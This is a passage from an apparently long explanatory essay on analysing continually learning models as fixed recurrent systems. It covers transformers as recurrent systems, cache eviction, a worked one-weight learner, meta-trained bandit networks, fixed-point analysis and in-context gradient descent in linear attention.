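# Can models that keep learning be analysed as fixed recurrent systems?

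## What is fixed and what changes in a model that keeps learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers usually then stop training and copy the weights onto their servers. These weights are called frozen because they stay the same for every request from every user.

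Some models keep learning after training. A large language model, a network trained to continue text, can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Software built around such a model can save notes during one job and include them in the model's input for the next. Other systems update their weights while people use them.

Continued learning is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs by examining their internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in a way that is common in the field: the network learns parameters that implement algorithms, and these turn an input into an output by transforming the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. On this view, the algorithms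 stay fixed while the activations change with the input. But if the model is still learning, some of what it will do next month depends on data it has not yet received, and inspecting today's weights cannot reveal that part of its behaviour.

One response is to count everything that changes during learning, including the weights, as part of the model's state, and to treat learning as part of a single fixed rule that updates this state. This is nearly always formally possible, but it is harder to tell whether it helps with the analysis.

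### A rule and a state

A fixed recurrent system has a state s. At each step t it takes an input x and gives an output y, according to two equations:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t))

y(t) = G(s(t), x(t))

The update rule F and the output function G never change. The state is everything that past inputs have changed and that affects later outputs. In a pocket calculator, the number stored in memory is state, but the circuit that multiplies is part of the rule because inputs don't change it. A log file that nothing reads again is not state, even though inputs change it, because it doesn't affect later outputs.

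The name comes from recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and pass a vector of activations from each step to the next. Their frozen weights define F, and the vector is s. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words). It looks quite different from a recurrent network because, at every new token, each of its attention layers uses all the earlier ones. The layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it mixes into the result. The keys and values of old tokens stay the same, so most programs store them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again.

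*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) points out that a transformer is a recurrent system. At each token, a layer performs the same operation, adding one row to its stack of keys and one to its stack of values, then attending over both stacks. The only unusual feature is that the state grows. After reading t tokens, a transformer carries t vectors per layer, whereas an ordinary recurrent network carries one.

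You can stop the cache growing by dropping rows. Oren and colleagues tried a policy that drops the row receiving the least attention at each step once the cache passes a set limit. They tested it on language models of about seven billion parameters, with texts of 4,096 tokens. With an eighth of the cache, the models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) stayed within 0.4 points of the full-cache result on a test set of whole books. Answering questions about research papers took half the cache to stay within one point of the full-cache score. Predicting ordinary prose therefore takes much less state than the model stores, though looking up a detail takes more of it.

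The text so far could also be called the state, instead of the cache. A program without a cache can recompute every key and value from the text, and Oren and colleagues note that their argument covers this case too. As long as the weights are frozen, the text and the cache carry the same information, so the choice between them hardly matters. Once the weights change, the choice matters because the cached keys and values were computed with the old weights, and recomputing them from the text would give different ones.

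A model can learn while in use in two main ways. With in-context learning, it improves at a task using material in its input, without any change to its stored weights. The state changes and the rule stays fixed. With online updating, the stored weights change in response to the data the model processes while in use. Those weights are then part of the state, because they depend on past inputs and affect later outputs.

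Someone inspecting a model therefore has three things to examine: the frozen parameters, the present state and the update rule. For a frozen transformer, the wethe weights file and the program that runs it give you F, at least in the sense that you can execute it. What the model has picked up from the current conversation is in the cache, not the file. For a model with online updating, a copy of today's weights is a copy of part of the state. The update rule is in the training code, which defines the error measure, how errors become weight changes and how examples are chosen. Inspecting the weights thus means examining part of F in a frozen transformer, but part of the state in a model with online updating.

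### Moving the weights into the state

A model with weights θ answers an input x with f(θ, x), and a training procedure changes θ after each step. If we treat f with its current weights as the rule, the rule changes at every step. To remove this change, we list what the training procedure reads when it computes the new weights.

The update procedure reads the old weights and the memory of the optimiser, the part of the program that decides how far to move each weight. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) defines the training state as a pair (θ, ω), where ω holds running averages of past changes, the learning-rate schedule and anything else needed to continue training. It stresses that an optimiser step alters ω as well as θ. If the procedure shuffles or samples, it also reads the internal state r of a random-number generator, which is ordinarily a deterministic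 function of the generator's seed. If it trains on stored data, it reads the store D and the settings that determine which examples are drawn from it.

Let the state S consist of (θ, ω, r, D) and any activations or cache that the model carries from step to step. At every step, the same program F computes the next value of each component from S and x alone. The output f(θ, x) also depends only on S and x, so we can write it as G(S, x). Neither F nor G changes, so the whole is a fixed recurrent system. This follows directly from defining S to include everything that the program updates.

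Training can still be written as one fixed rule F when the update has a time index, provided the state includes the step counter. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), for example, describes training as a state s(t), which includes the parameters, and an update h(t) that moves it to s(t+1). It says this form captures most large-scale training algorithms. The index usually stands for something routine, such as the learning rate planned for step t. With the step counter in the state, F can look up the right h, apply it and add one to the counter.

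The most general version of the argument comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent by a finite set of states, a starting state, a function u that computes the next state from the current state and the latest action and observation, and a policy that gives the probability of each action in each state. The paper says it may be convenient to think of an agent as having a separate function that updates its policy, but all such structure "can be folded in the state-update function". Its examples are DQN and MuZero, two well-known agents whose weights change a great deal as they learn to play games. The paper notes that because u is deterministic, the claim covers only agents without access to random bits. Including an agent with a source of physical randomness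 requires a small change, such as counting each random draw as part of the input.

Abel and colleagues also include update rules in the agent's state, so even a program that rewrites its own learning procedure can be analysed as a fixed system. The procedure is data stored in S, and F is the interpreter that runs whatever procedure S contains, so F stays the same when the procedure changes.

The argument fails if what happens next can differ between two occasions with the same state and input, because the description of the system is then missing something.

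Engineers are one influence on the model that tends to be missing from S. They halve the learning rate when they dislike a training curve, replace the filter on the training data, or release a new version. One could in principle add the engineers to S, but nobody has an F that describes how they make these decisions.

The description must also include how training data is selected. Suppose a company picks some of today's conversations for tonight's update. If the description leaves out how it picks them, the same weights and the same conversation can lead to different weights tomorrow. Treating the chosen examples as input makes F fixed again, but then no one can use F to predict anything without being given the stream of data. If the choice depends on how the model has been behaving, the description also omits how that behaviour affects the model's own training.

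### A learner with one weight

A learner with a single weight w illustrates all this. It receives a number x and guesses wx. Then it receives the right answer y and adds half the error times the input, 0.5(y − wx)x, to w. Suppose w starts at 0 and the learner receives the pair (x, y) = (1, 2) three times. The first guess is 0, the error is 2, and w becomes 1. The second guess is 1, the error is 1, and w becomes 1.5. The third guess is 1.5, the error is 0.5, and w becomes 1.75.

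Seen as a predictor, this thing has been four different functions in a row. Seen as a recurrent system it has been one. The state is w, the input is the pair, and the update rule is

F(w, (x, y)) = w + 0.5(y − wx)x = (1 − 0.5x²)w + 0.5xy

from beginning to end.

You can't predict where the learner ends up from the starting weight alone. If it is shown (1, −2) instead of (1, 2), w goes from the same zero to −1, −1.5 and −1.75. From a snapshot taken halfway, at w = 1.5, you can work out exactly how the learner answers now, but not where the weight is going. To predict that, you need both the rule and the data. After n presentations of (1, 2), the weight is 2(1 − 0.5ⁿ), which approaches 2.

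The rule is useful even before the data are known in full. Suppose only that every pair obeys y = 2x, so that the ideal weight is 2. Each presentation then multiplies the distance between w and 2 by (1 − 0.5x²). With x = 1 the factor is 0.5, and w converges to 2. With x = 2 the factor is −1, and repeating the pair (2, 4) moves the weight from 0 to 4 and back indefinitely. With x = 3 the factor is −3.5, and repeating the pair (3, 6) takes the weight from 0 to 9, then −22.5, then 87.75, growing in size without bound. The ideal weight is the same in all three cases, so the difference in behaviour comes from the size of x. A line of algebra on F reveals this difference, which can't be seen by inspecting the starting weight w = 0.

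Optimiser memory is easy to add to the state. The learner can keep a velocity v, initially zero. At each step, v becomes half its old value plus the usual correction, and w then changes by v. Under the pair (1, 2), the weight now goes 1, 2, 2.5. It reaches the ideal value at the second step, then moves past it. Someone who recorded only w would have thought learning had finished at the second step. Including v in the state explains the third step, because v was still 1 and half of it carried over.

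The number w also doesn't have to be a weight. A frozen recurrent network could hold it as an activation and update it by the same formula, and the guesses would be identical. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2020) builds a system on this equivalence. It connects many copies of one small recurrent network, which share a few parameters but have separate states, so that the states can be read as the weights of an ordinary network. The paper describes this as "blurring the distinction between a weight and an activation". Fast weights, which some layers rewrite as they process input, blur it too. Whether a number is state depends on its history and its effect on later outputs, whatever the programmer named the variable.

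### Where an update lands

For practical purposes it still helps to know which part of a system learned something, since a company can delete a notes file far more easily than it can undo a change to a billion weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, keeps the two apart in its definition of a learning update:

(θ(n+1), s(n+1)) = Uₙ(θ(n), s(n), e(n))

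θ is the model's parameters, and s is whatever learning state persists outside them. In an agent, s includes memories and stored skills, and it belongs to the harness, the software that assembles the model's context and carries out its actions. This s is narrower than the state S above, which also includes θ. The experience e is the data and feedback available for the update, and n counts updates, so one e can contain the records of many interactions. An update can change the parameters, the external state or both. For a frozen model, the formula reduces to Uₙ(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′), and the benchmark's team tested only agents of this kind.

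The paper sorts the familiar methods by where their updates land:

| Way of learning | Parameters θ | External state s |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on experience | change | may hold old examples or statistics |
| In-context learning | stay the same | changes if the context carries over |
| Test-time training (optimising on the inputs met in use) | change in some versions | changes in others, as an adaptive memory |
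| Notes and stored skills | stay the same | changes |
| Extra computation on one answer, nothing kept | stay the same | stays the same |

The last row shows that the formula's result depends on the size of a step. A model that works on a problem for ten minutes keeps adding to its cache, so its state changes with every token. If the program then discards the cache, nothing has changed between one update and the next, and by this formula the model has not learned.

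The subscript n on U covers two different cases. *Continual Learning Exam* observes that revised learning procedures stored in s can change the effective U at the following step. The system can still be analysed as fixed in this case, as with the program that rewrites itself, because a constant rule behind the varying U reads its instructions from s. If a developer replaces the harness between two updates, there is no constant rule behind the change. The notation is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding out who changed what.

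### Whether a system counts as learning

If a learner is only a fixed rule acting on a state, it is unclear what counts as learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives a relative answer that fits this case well.

An agent can be defined as a function from histories (everything it has done and observed so far) to probabilities of actions. A basis is a set of agents, usually simpler ones, chosen as a reference. A learning rule picks one member of the basis after each history. If some learning rule reproduces an agent's behaviour exactly, the basis "generates" that agent, and the agent can be described as searching through the basis. For a neural network trained in the ordinary way, the basis might be the network with every possible setting of its weights, and the learning rule would be gradient descent, the standard training method.

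An agent "sometimes reaches" a basis if, after some possible course of events, it behaves like one member of the basis forever. A continual learning agent, relative to a basis, is one that the basis generates and that never reaches it, so its search never stops.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the benefit of continuing to learn with an environment that contains ten hidden tasks and switches between them with a probability of 0.001 per step. They compare an agent with a constant learning rate to one whose rate shrinks to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant rate collects more reward, a result they call unsurprising.

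Their first theorem states that for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many bases that generate the agent without containing it. To construct one, suppose the possible histories are numbered. One agent copies the original on even-numbered histories and does something else on odd-numbered ones, and a second agent does the reverse. Neither is the original, but a rule that picks the first agent on even-numbered histories and the second on odd-numbered ones reproduces it exactly. Any agent can therefore be described as "searching" a basis, even one that has never learned anything. At the other extreme, every agent reaches the set of all agents because it is already a member, so no agent is a continual learner relative to that set.

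Abel and colleagues address the objection that this makes their definition empty. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning will rest on some arbitrary reference object. They also argue that the choice of basis is much less free in practice than in the theorem, because hardware budgets and the problem at hand determine which networks and training methods anyone can use. The second reply is better because it rules out the parity trick, which no engineer would build. It doesn't single out one correct basis, though, and there are at least two sensible ones for deciding which parts of a model are frozen and which change.

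The one-weight learner shows both. If the basis is all fixed predictors, one for each value of w, and the learner is shown (1, 2) forever, its weight goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, always getting closer to 2 but never reaching it. The learner therefore never settles on a member of the basis, so by the definition it is a continual learner, even though the changes are negligible after thirty steps. The paper mentions variants that require only approximate agreement, under which the learner would soon count as finished. If the basis is instead all one-weight recurrent systems, each with its own starting weight and update rule, the learner is a member of the basis from the first step and so learns nothing relative to this basis.

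Both verdicts are correct, because each uses a different reference set. The same is true of a language model with frozen weights that improves at a task over the course of a prompt. It keeps changing relative to the set of fixed responders but stays the same relative to the set of frozen transformers. People who argue over whether such a model "really learns" often disagree only because they use different reference sets.

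### What the description would have to deliver

Formally, a model that keeps learning can be analysed as a fixed recurrent system, provided that the description includes everything the update depends on. This result is weak because a complete record of every weight change, with a step counter to look up the next entry, also meets the definition without explaining any of the changes.

There are cases where the description earns its keep. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers*, ask what happens when a frozen transformer generates text forever with nobody interrupting. The cache grows without limit, which sounds hopeless, so they replace it by the distribution of its entries: what proportion of the stored vectors lies where. After t tokens one more token shifts this distribution by only about 1/t. The state moves more and more slowly, and in the long run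 the random process follows a deterministic equation,

dη/ds = Γ(η) − η

where η is the distribution, s is here a measure of time that grows like the logarithm of t, and Γ(η) is the average distribution of the next entry if one holds the history at η.

The paper uses this to prove that every transformer in the broad class it studies has a threshold temperature above which the distribution settles to a single limit, whatever the prompt was. Raising a language model's temperature makes its choice of the next token more random. No single temperature works for every transformer in the class, and the paper constructs a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of three tokens that fails to converge. These theorems are about the limit, and whether the thresholds of deployed models are anywhere near the temperatures people run them at is a separate, empirical question. Still, nobody could have found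 the result by examining the weights one at a time or by examining a single cache.

The analysis depends on a summary of the state whose entries keep a fixed dimension, and on steps that shrink. A model that updates its weights from its users' data at a constant learning rate may have neither, and it keeps receiving data from outside.

In their work on bounded agents, Abel and colleagues define the smallest number of states that suffices to reproduce an agent's behaviour from a given moment on. This number can never rise over time. It is one for an agent that faces a row of slot machines and has permanently settled on fixed odds of playing each. A small number would mean that a compact description of the behaviour exists, however large the machinery that produced it. But Abel and colleagues leave efficient methods of estimating the number for an actual agent to future work.

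For a large model that keeps learning, F is the entire training program, and S is billions of weights plus the optimiser's memory and the stored data. Running F is the surest way to find out what it does to S, and the company training the model is already running it. Is there a description of F and S, short of the run itself, that lets us predict something we could not predict from the weights alone?

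## Recurrent networks trained to learn with their weights frozen

Small recurrent networks can be trained to learn new tasks without any further change to their weights. These networks can be described as fixed recurrent systems, and the description can be as short as four numbers. The state is a vector of fixed length, the rule is a few lines of arithmetic, and for the simplest tasks statisticians worked out long ago what an ideal learner would have to keep track of. Treating a learner as a fixed recurrent system is therefore most likely to work for these networks.

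### Two loops

A frozen network can store the weight of the one-weight learner as an activation, so it can in principle learn without changing its own weights. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) recounts that Cotter and Conwell argued for this in 1990 and 1991, calling it fixed-weight learning, and returned to it with Younger in 1999. It was harder to find weights that make a network learn this way. Earlier work on learning to learn relied on evolutionary search, which worked only for small models. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) instead used the ordinary training method for recurrent networks.

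*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes how a recurrent network can be trained to learn with its weights frozen. At each step, the network receives a number x, along with the correct answer for the previous step, and has to output the matching y for a function it has not seen before. Each training sequence uses a different function from the same family, so no setting of the weights can store the answer. The error falls only if the weights come to implement a general method for working out the current function from the answers so far and holding the result in the activations.

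Wang's team then moved the method to reinforcement learning, where nobody supplies the right answer. Their simplest task was a two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines ("arms") with unknown odds. For each of 20,000 pairs, the outer loop drew a winning probability between 0 and 1 for each arm, reset the activations, ran the network for 100 trials and adjusted the weights to raise the total reward. On each trial of the inner loop, the network received its last action, its last reward and the trial number, updated its activations and picked an arm.

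After training, the team set the outer loop's learning rate to zero, which froze the weights, and gave the network new machines. Any improvement during those 100 trials had to come from the activations of 48 LSTM units (long short-term memory, a recurrent design whose cells can hold a value over many steps). The frozen networks lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index method, which is optimal for this problem. These results are for the best five of 100 training configurations, which the team chose on separate test episodes, so they don't show how well such training usually works. When the team removed the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance level.

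So the weights contain whatever all the training bandits had in common, not the answer to any particular one. In a second experiment, the arms were linked so that one arm's reward probability was always 1 minus the other's. Networks trained on linked arms played them about as well as the Gittins method and better than networks trained on independent arms, but they were worse than those networks at playing independent arms.

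The learning procedure in the inner loop can also differ a lot from the one that trained the network. Wang and colleagues tested a version of the task where the odds changed during play, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others, and fitted a simple learning formula to the frozen network's choices. The fitted learning rate was higher in the fast episodes, even though the weights stayed fixed and the training code did not specify that rate. In a model with online updating, you can read the update rule in the code. Here the outer loop has stored the rule in the weights, so it has to be worked out by analysing the network.

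Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, built a rather different learner, with 500 to 3,000 model neurons running in continuous time. The network produces two outputs, a signal and a context, and both feed back into it. In the simplest task, the pretraining targets were three sine waves with periods of 10, 15 and 20, each with its own constant context value. During pretraining, the network also received the error, which is the difference between its signal and the target. Only the weights to the outputs changed.

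The team then froze all the weights and fed in the error for a wave with a period the network had never produced. Within a few cycles the network's output matched the wave. When they removed the error and held the context at its recent average, the network kept producing the new wave. This worked for periods between the trained ones and slightly outside their range. It also worked for much harder targets, with networks of 3,000 neurons learning close to 90% of unseen periodic curves built from ten harmonics. In another task, a network learned to imitate a pendulum pushed by random noise, and then produced the right motion when the team pushed with a triangular wave instead. It must have learned something like the pendulum's law of motion, since the test curve looked nothing like the ones it had imitated.

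### Finding the states that stand still

A network of a thousand units has a state of a thousand numbers, too many for a person to follow. The best-known way around this, from Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* (2012), is to look for fixed points, which are states that the network's update rule leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, a smooth rule is nearly linear, and linear systems are easy to solve.

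Their original version is for continuous time. For a network that moves in steps, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the equivalent. Hold the input x constant and define

q(s) = ½|F(s, x) − s|²

q is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step, so it is zero only at fixed points. To find these points, researchers record the network as it runs, take a few hundred of the states it passed through, and use an optimiser to adjust s from each one so that q falls. Minimising q finds both stable and unstable fixed points, whereas running the network forward would find only the stable ones, because the state moves away from the others.

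Researchers then compute the Jacobian J at each fixed point s\*. J is the table of derivatives that gives the change in each component of the next state for a small change in each component of the present one. A small displacement δ from s\* becomes Jδ after one step and J²δ after two. Finally, they find the eigenvectors of J, which are the directions that J stretches or shrinks without turning, and the factor for each, called its eigenvalue. A displacement along an eigenvector shrinks if the eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size and grows if it is larger. If a pair of eigenvalues is complex, the state circles the fixed point.

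The one-weight learner is a good test case. If every pair obeys y = 2x and x is not 0, then F(w) = w only at w = 2, so the learner has one fixed point. The Jacobian is the number 1 − 0.5x², which, as shown earlier, determines whether the learner converges or diverges.

Sussillo and Barak also keep states where q is small but not zero, which they call slow points. The linear description still works near a slow point if the displacement from it is large enough to outweigh the slow drift but small enough that the rule's curvature doesn't matter.

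Their main demonstration uses a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse and ignore the other two inputs, so the network has to be able to store eight combinations of signs. A search starting from 600 recorded states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The remaining 16 were saddles, each stable in 999 directions and unstable in one.

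The network uses the saddles to switch between stable points. Sussillo and Barak took one switch and raised the strength of the pulse in small increments from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle, then crossed to the other stable point. This is better evidence than the map of points alone, because they intervened on the network and saw the predicted result.

None of this was visible in the weights, and comparing weights across networks would have been misleading. The review *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same layout of fixed points. The description in terms of F and S captures what these networks share.

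A stable point in a trained network may not be a result of training. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) applies the method to the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates its state over a series of ticks. Holding the memory constant at each tick gives a single attracting fixed point. As the memory changes, this point moves along a curve, and the state follows one tick behind. But an untrained copy also had an attracting fixed point every time, and its pull was even stronger than in a copy where only the recurrent part was untrained, so the attraction comes from the architecture.

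Klos and colleagues used the same style of analysis on their sine-wave network, plotting its state against the context and the directions of greatest variation. The trained waves appear as closed orbits at different context values, and during learning the error pushes the state onto a new orbit of similar shape. When the error stops and the context is free to vary, the state drifts to an orbit whose signal approximates one of the trained waves. Holding the context constant prevents this drift, and nearby states then return to the new orbit. As far as this analysis shows, what the network has learned about the new wave is stored in the context value, and it persists because the experimenters hold that value constant. A description of the network's state therefore has to include the context as well as the neurons' activations.

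Fixed points require a constant input, which a network rarely receives while it is learning. Sussillo and Barak trained another network, of 200 units, to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input. Each frequency had its own fixed point, which existed only at that input value. A linear approximation around that point predicted the frequency well, even though the network's state was circling far from it. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) applies the method to memory tasks by sampling states from the delays between stimuli, when the input is constant.

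A slot-machine player has no such delays. Every pull brings new evidence, and an ideal record of it never stands still at all.

### A two-armed bandit by hand

Each arm has two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. A win adds 1 to α, and a loss adds 1 to β. If, before any pulls, the arm's winning probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, then Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives the expected reward of the next pull as α/(α + β). This is 1/2 for an untried arm. After three wins and one loss, α is 4 and β is 2, so the expected reward is 4/6.

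The three wins and the loss can come in four orders, and the estimate takes a different route in each:

| Order | After 1 pull | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loss, win, win, win | 1/3 | 2/4 | 3/5 | 4/6 |
| win, loss, win, win | 2/3 | 2/4 | 3/5 | 4/6 |
| win, win, loss, win | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 4/6 |
| win, win, win, loss | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 4/6 |

From the fourth pull on, the order of the first four results makes no difference to the estimate. Another win takes it to 5/7 and another loss takes it to 4/7, whichever row you started from. Statisticians call α and β sufficient statistics because they keep everything about the past that is useful for predicting the future. Twenty pulls of one arm can produce 1,048,576 different sequences but only 21 different pairs of counts.

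The best choice of arm also depends on how many pulls remain. If the first arm stands at 4/6 and nobody has tried the second, a player with one pull left should take the first, but a player with many pulls left may do better to try the second, because it could turn out to be excellent. The Gittins method uses each arm's counts to compute a score that includes the value of learning how good that arm is. The optimal player's state therefore consists of four numbers, two for each arm.

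A network need not store those four numbers explicitly. Its activations after "loss, win, win, win" may differ in dozens of units from its activations after "win, win, win, loss". The two states are equivalent if they lead to the same choices now and after every possible continuation. A difference that never affects an output doesn't count as state in the sense used here.

### Comparing two machines

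Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, asked whether trained networks have states equivalent to those of Bayes-optimal agents. They borrowed the definition of simulation from theoretical computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a map φ from N's states to M's states that meets two conditions. Whenever an input takes N from s to s′, the same input takes M from φ(s) to φ(s′), and M in state φ(s) gives the same output as N in state s. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

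With continuous states nobody can check every case, so the team measured how nearly the conditions hold:

1. Give both machines the same history. For bandits, let the trained network play and feed its actions and rewards to the optimal player as well.
2. Reduce the network's state to a few directions of greatest variation, as many as there are numbers in the optimal state (two to four).
3. Train a separate small network to serve as φ, using 500 episodes.
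4. On 500 fresh episodes, measure the squared distance between the translated states and the real ones. This is the state mismatch.
5. Put the translated state into the other machine and compare its output with the original output. This is the output mismatch.
6. Do it all again in the other direction.

The team trained ten LSTMs on each of 14 tasks, with episodes of 20 steps. In ten of the tasks, the network had to predict the next item in a random series, such as tosses of a biased coin or draws from a bell curve with an unknown mean. The other four tasks were two-armed bandits. The networks had states of 64 numbers for the prediction tasks and 512 for the bandits.

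The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal solutions. Translating network states into optimal states gave low mismatch in both states and outputs in nearly every case. Translating optimal states into network states often gave outputs that did not match. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep more information than they need, so that heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to different states in the network but to the same state in the optimal predictor.

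Extra information in the network's state would break the translation in only one direction. If a network stores the counts perfectly and also the latest result, as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, φ can translate from the network to the optimal player by dropping the extra number. To translate back, φ has to estimate that number from the counts alone. After three wins and a loss, the latest result was a win in three of the four equally likely orders, so the best estimate is 0.75, and its average squared error is 0.1875 however good φ is. If the extra number doesn't affect the network's choices, the output mismatch will still be zero. Mikulik and colleagues found mismatched outputs too, so the extra information seems to have had some effect in their networks.

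I would not lean too hard on that last step.

Part of the mismatch may come from how the translated state is put into the network. φ supplies only two to four numbers, and the team set the network's remaining directions to their averages over 500 episodes. A network that uses those directions even modestly would give slightly wrong outputs, even if its states were otherwise equivalent.

In many tasks, untrained networks had about as low a state mismatch as trained ones. A large random network tends to map each history to a different point in state space, and a flexible enough φ can then recover the counts from those points. The reduction to a few directions is also a poor sign of learning, since it kept 93 to 98% of the variation before training and 88 to 97% after. A probe that reads the counts from a network's activations therefore shows that the information is there, but an untrained network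 may pass the same test. Distinguishing trained from untrained networks requires checking the outputs and the translation in both directions.

### Training the state to predict

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, tried to remove the surplus. Their standard agent has a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a narrow bottleneck layer, with eight units in the bandit task, and is trained entirely by reward. The altered agent has the same layers, but the recurrent layer and the bottleneck learn by predicting the next observation and reward, and reward trains only the part that turns the bottleneck's activity into an action. A penalty also discourages large changes in the bottleneck from one step to the next. The method is named after predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly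 predicts its own inputs.

On a two-armed bandit with 40 pulls, both agents came close to the optimal reward. Their states did not look alike. The table gives the state mismatch in hundredths, so lower is better:

| Translation | Reward only | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck to optimal state | 5.41 | 1.77 |
| Optimal state to bottleneck | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Recurrent layer to optimal state | 1.19 | 0.71 |
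| Optimal state to recurrent layer | 11.43 | 21.37 |

Training the recurrent layer on prediction fixed the problem at the bottleneck. The bottleneck's narrowness can't explain this, because the standard agent's bottleneck is just as narrow. Training the recurrent layer on reward as well brought no consistent improvement, and removing the penalty made the match worse on most tasks.

The last row matters more for the question of fixed recurrent systems, because the agent carries the recurrent layer from one step to the next and computes the bottleneck from it afresh each time. The recurrent layer is s in the two equations. Its surplus nearly doubled on this task. On some others, such as a bandit whose odds change during play, the surplus fell by half, but it never came close to the bottleneck's figures. Kuo and colleagues gave the agent a useful, clean readout of the optimal state, but they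 did not make the state itself minimal.

Whether the surplus does any harm depends on the task. In one of Kuo and colleagues' tests, there are eleven arms. One of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays very little, but the size of its payout reveals which arm pays 5 (0.3 means arm 3). Wang and colleagues had already trained agents to play a five-step version optimally with reward alone, using a separate input for each possible value of the previous reward. Kuo and colleagues fed in the previous reward as a single number, and their standard agent learned to pull the eleventh arm but did not use the information consistently. The predicting agent played optimally. A poor state and poor play therefore went together here, though this doesn't settle which caused the other.

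### How far the comparison reaches

The teams chose these tasks because a computer can calculate the optimal solution to each one. Mikulik and colleagues point out that simulation could compare any two agents, optimal or not. But translating a network into another machine explains the network only if somebody already understands the other machine, and for most tasks nobody can write down the sufficient statistics.

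The networks are also tiny by current standards. Their states hold a few hundred numbers, while a large language model has billions of weights. Mikulik and colleagues expect that the main difficulty with bigger agents will be generating test histories that cover enough of the situations an agent could meet. Their own histories last 20 steps, and whether a frozen network can keep learning over much longer ones is a separate question.

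There is some evidence about how these networks behave outside their training range, but very little about their states. Mikulik's networks still behaved well at 30 steps. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on a game in which the player listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. The sounds were right 70% of the time in training and 80% of the time in testing. The predicting agent scored about −16 and the standard agent about −26, against a near-optimal benchmark. These tests compare rewards, so they don't show whether a map φ that fits inside the trained range still fits outside it.

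A description of the state can at least suggest where a network might perform badly. When the arms are linked, one probability is always 1 minus the other, so a win on the first arm is exactly the same evidence as a loss on the second. Optimal play then requires only a count of the evidence for each arm. If a player has had one win on the first arm, and two wins and a loss on the second, each arm has two pieces of evidence in its favour. The count is the same if the arms are swapped. But if the arms are independent, the expected rewards are 2/3 for the first arm and 3/5 for the second after the original history, and the reverse after the swapped one, so the better arm for the next pull is different. A network that reaches the same state after both histories can't distinguish them later. Wang and colleagues found that training on linked arms hurt play on independent ones. They didn't examine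 the states, and a network that explored too little would also play worse. Comparing the network's states after those two histories would decide between the explanations.

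## Transformers that learn a regression from examples in the prompt

Researchers had to study the recurrent networks' states to find out how they learned, because nobody could read the learning rule off the weights. It can be read off the weights of one kind of transformer, whose task is linear regression. The prompt contains pairs of an input x and an answer y that follow one linear rule, then a new x, and the model has to supply the missing y. Every prompt uses a different linear rule, just as every pair of slot machines had different odds.

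Research on these models has produced two similar-sounding claims. The first is that a frozen transformer runs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. This is a claim about which algorithm the model runs, so it may be true of some models and not others. The second is that reading a context has the same effect as changing the weights. This follows from a few lines of algebra and holds even for a transformer with random weights.

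### A gradient step inside an attention layer

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives parameter values that make a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, carry out one step of gradient descent. Ordinary attention passes the match scores between query and keys through softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights.

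Each example is one token that holds both xᵢ and yᵢ. The new input x is a token with a zero in place of its answer, and only the examples supply keys and values. Now suppose a linear model starts with all its weights w at zero. One step of gradient descent on half the average squared error over N examples, with learning rate η, gives

w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the model's prediction for the new input is then

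w·x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The second formula is also linear attention. The new input is the query, each old input is a key, xᵢ·x is the match between query and key, and each old answer is a value. The frozen weights only have to pick out the right part of each token and multiply by η/N.

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η/N = 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, so the prediction for the input 3 is 3. The attention layer gets the same prediction from 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6), without computing w.

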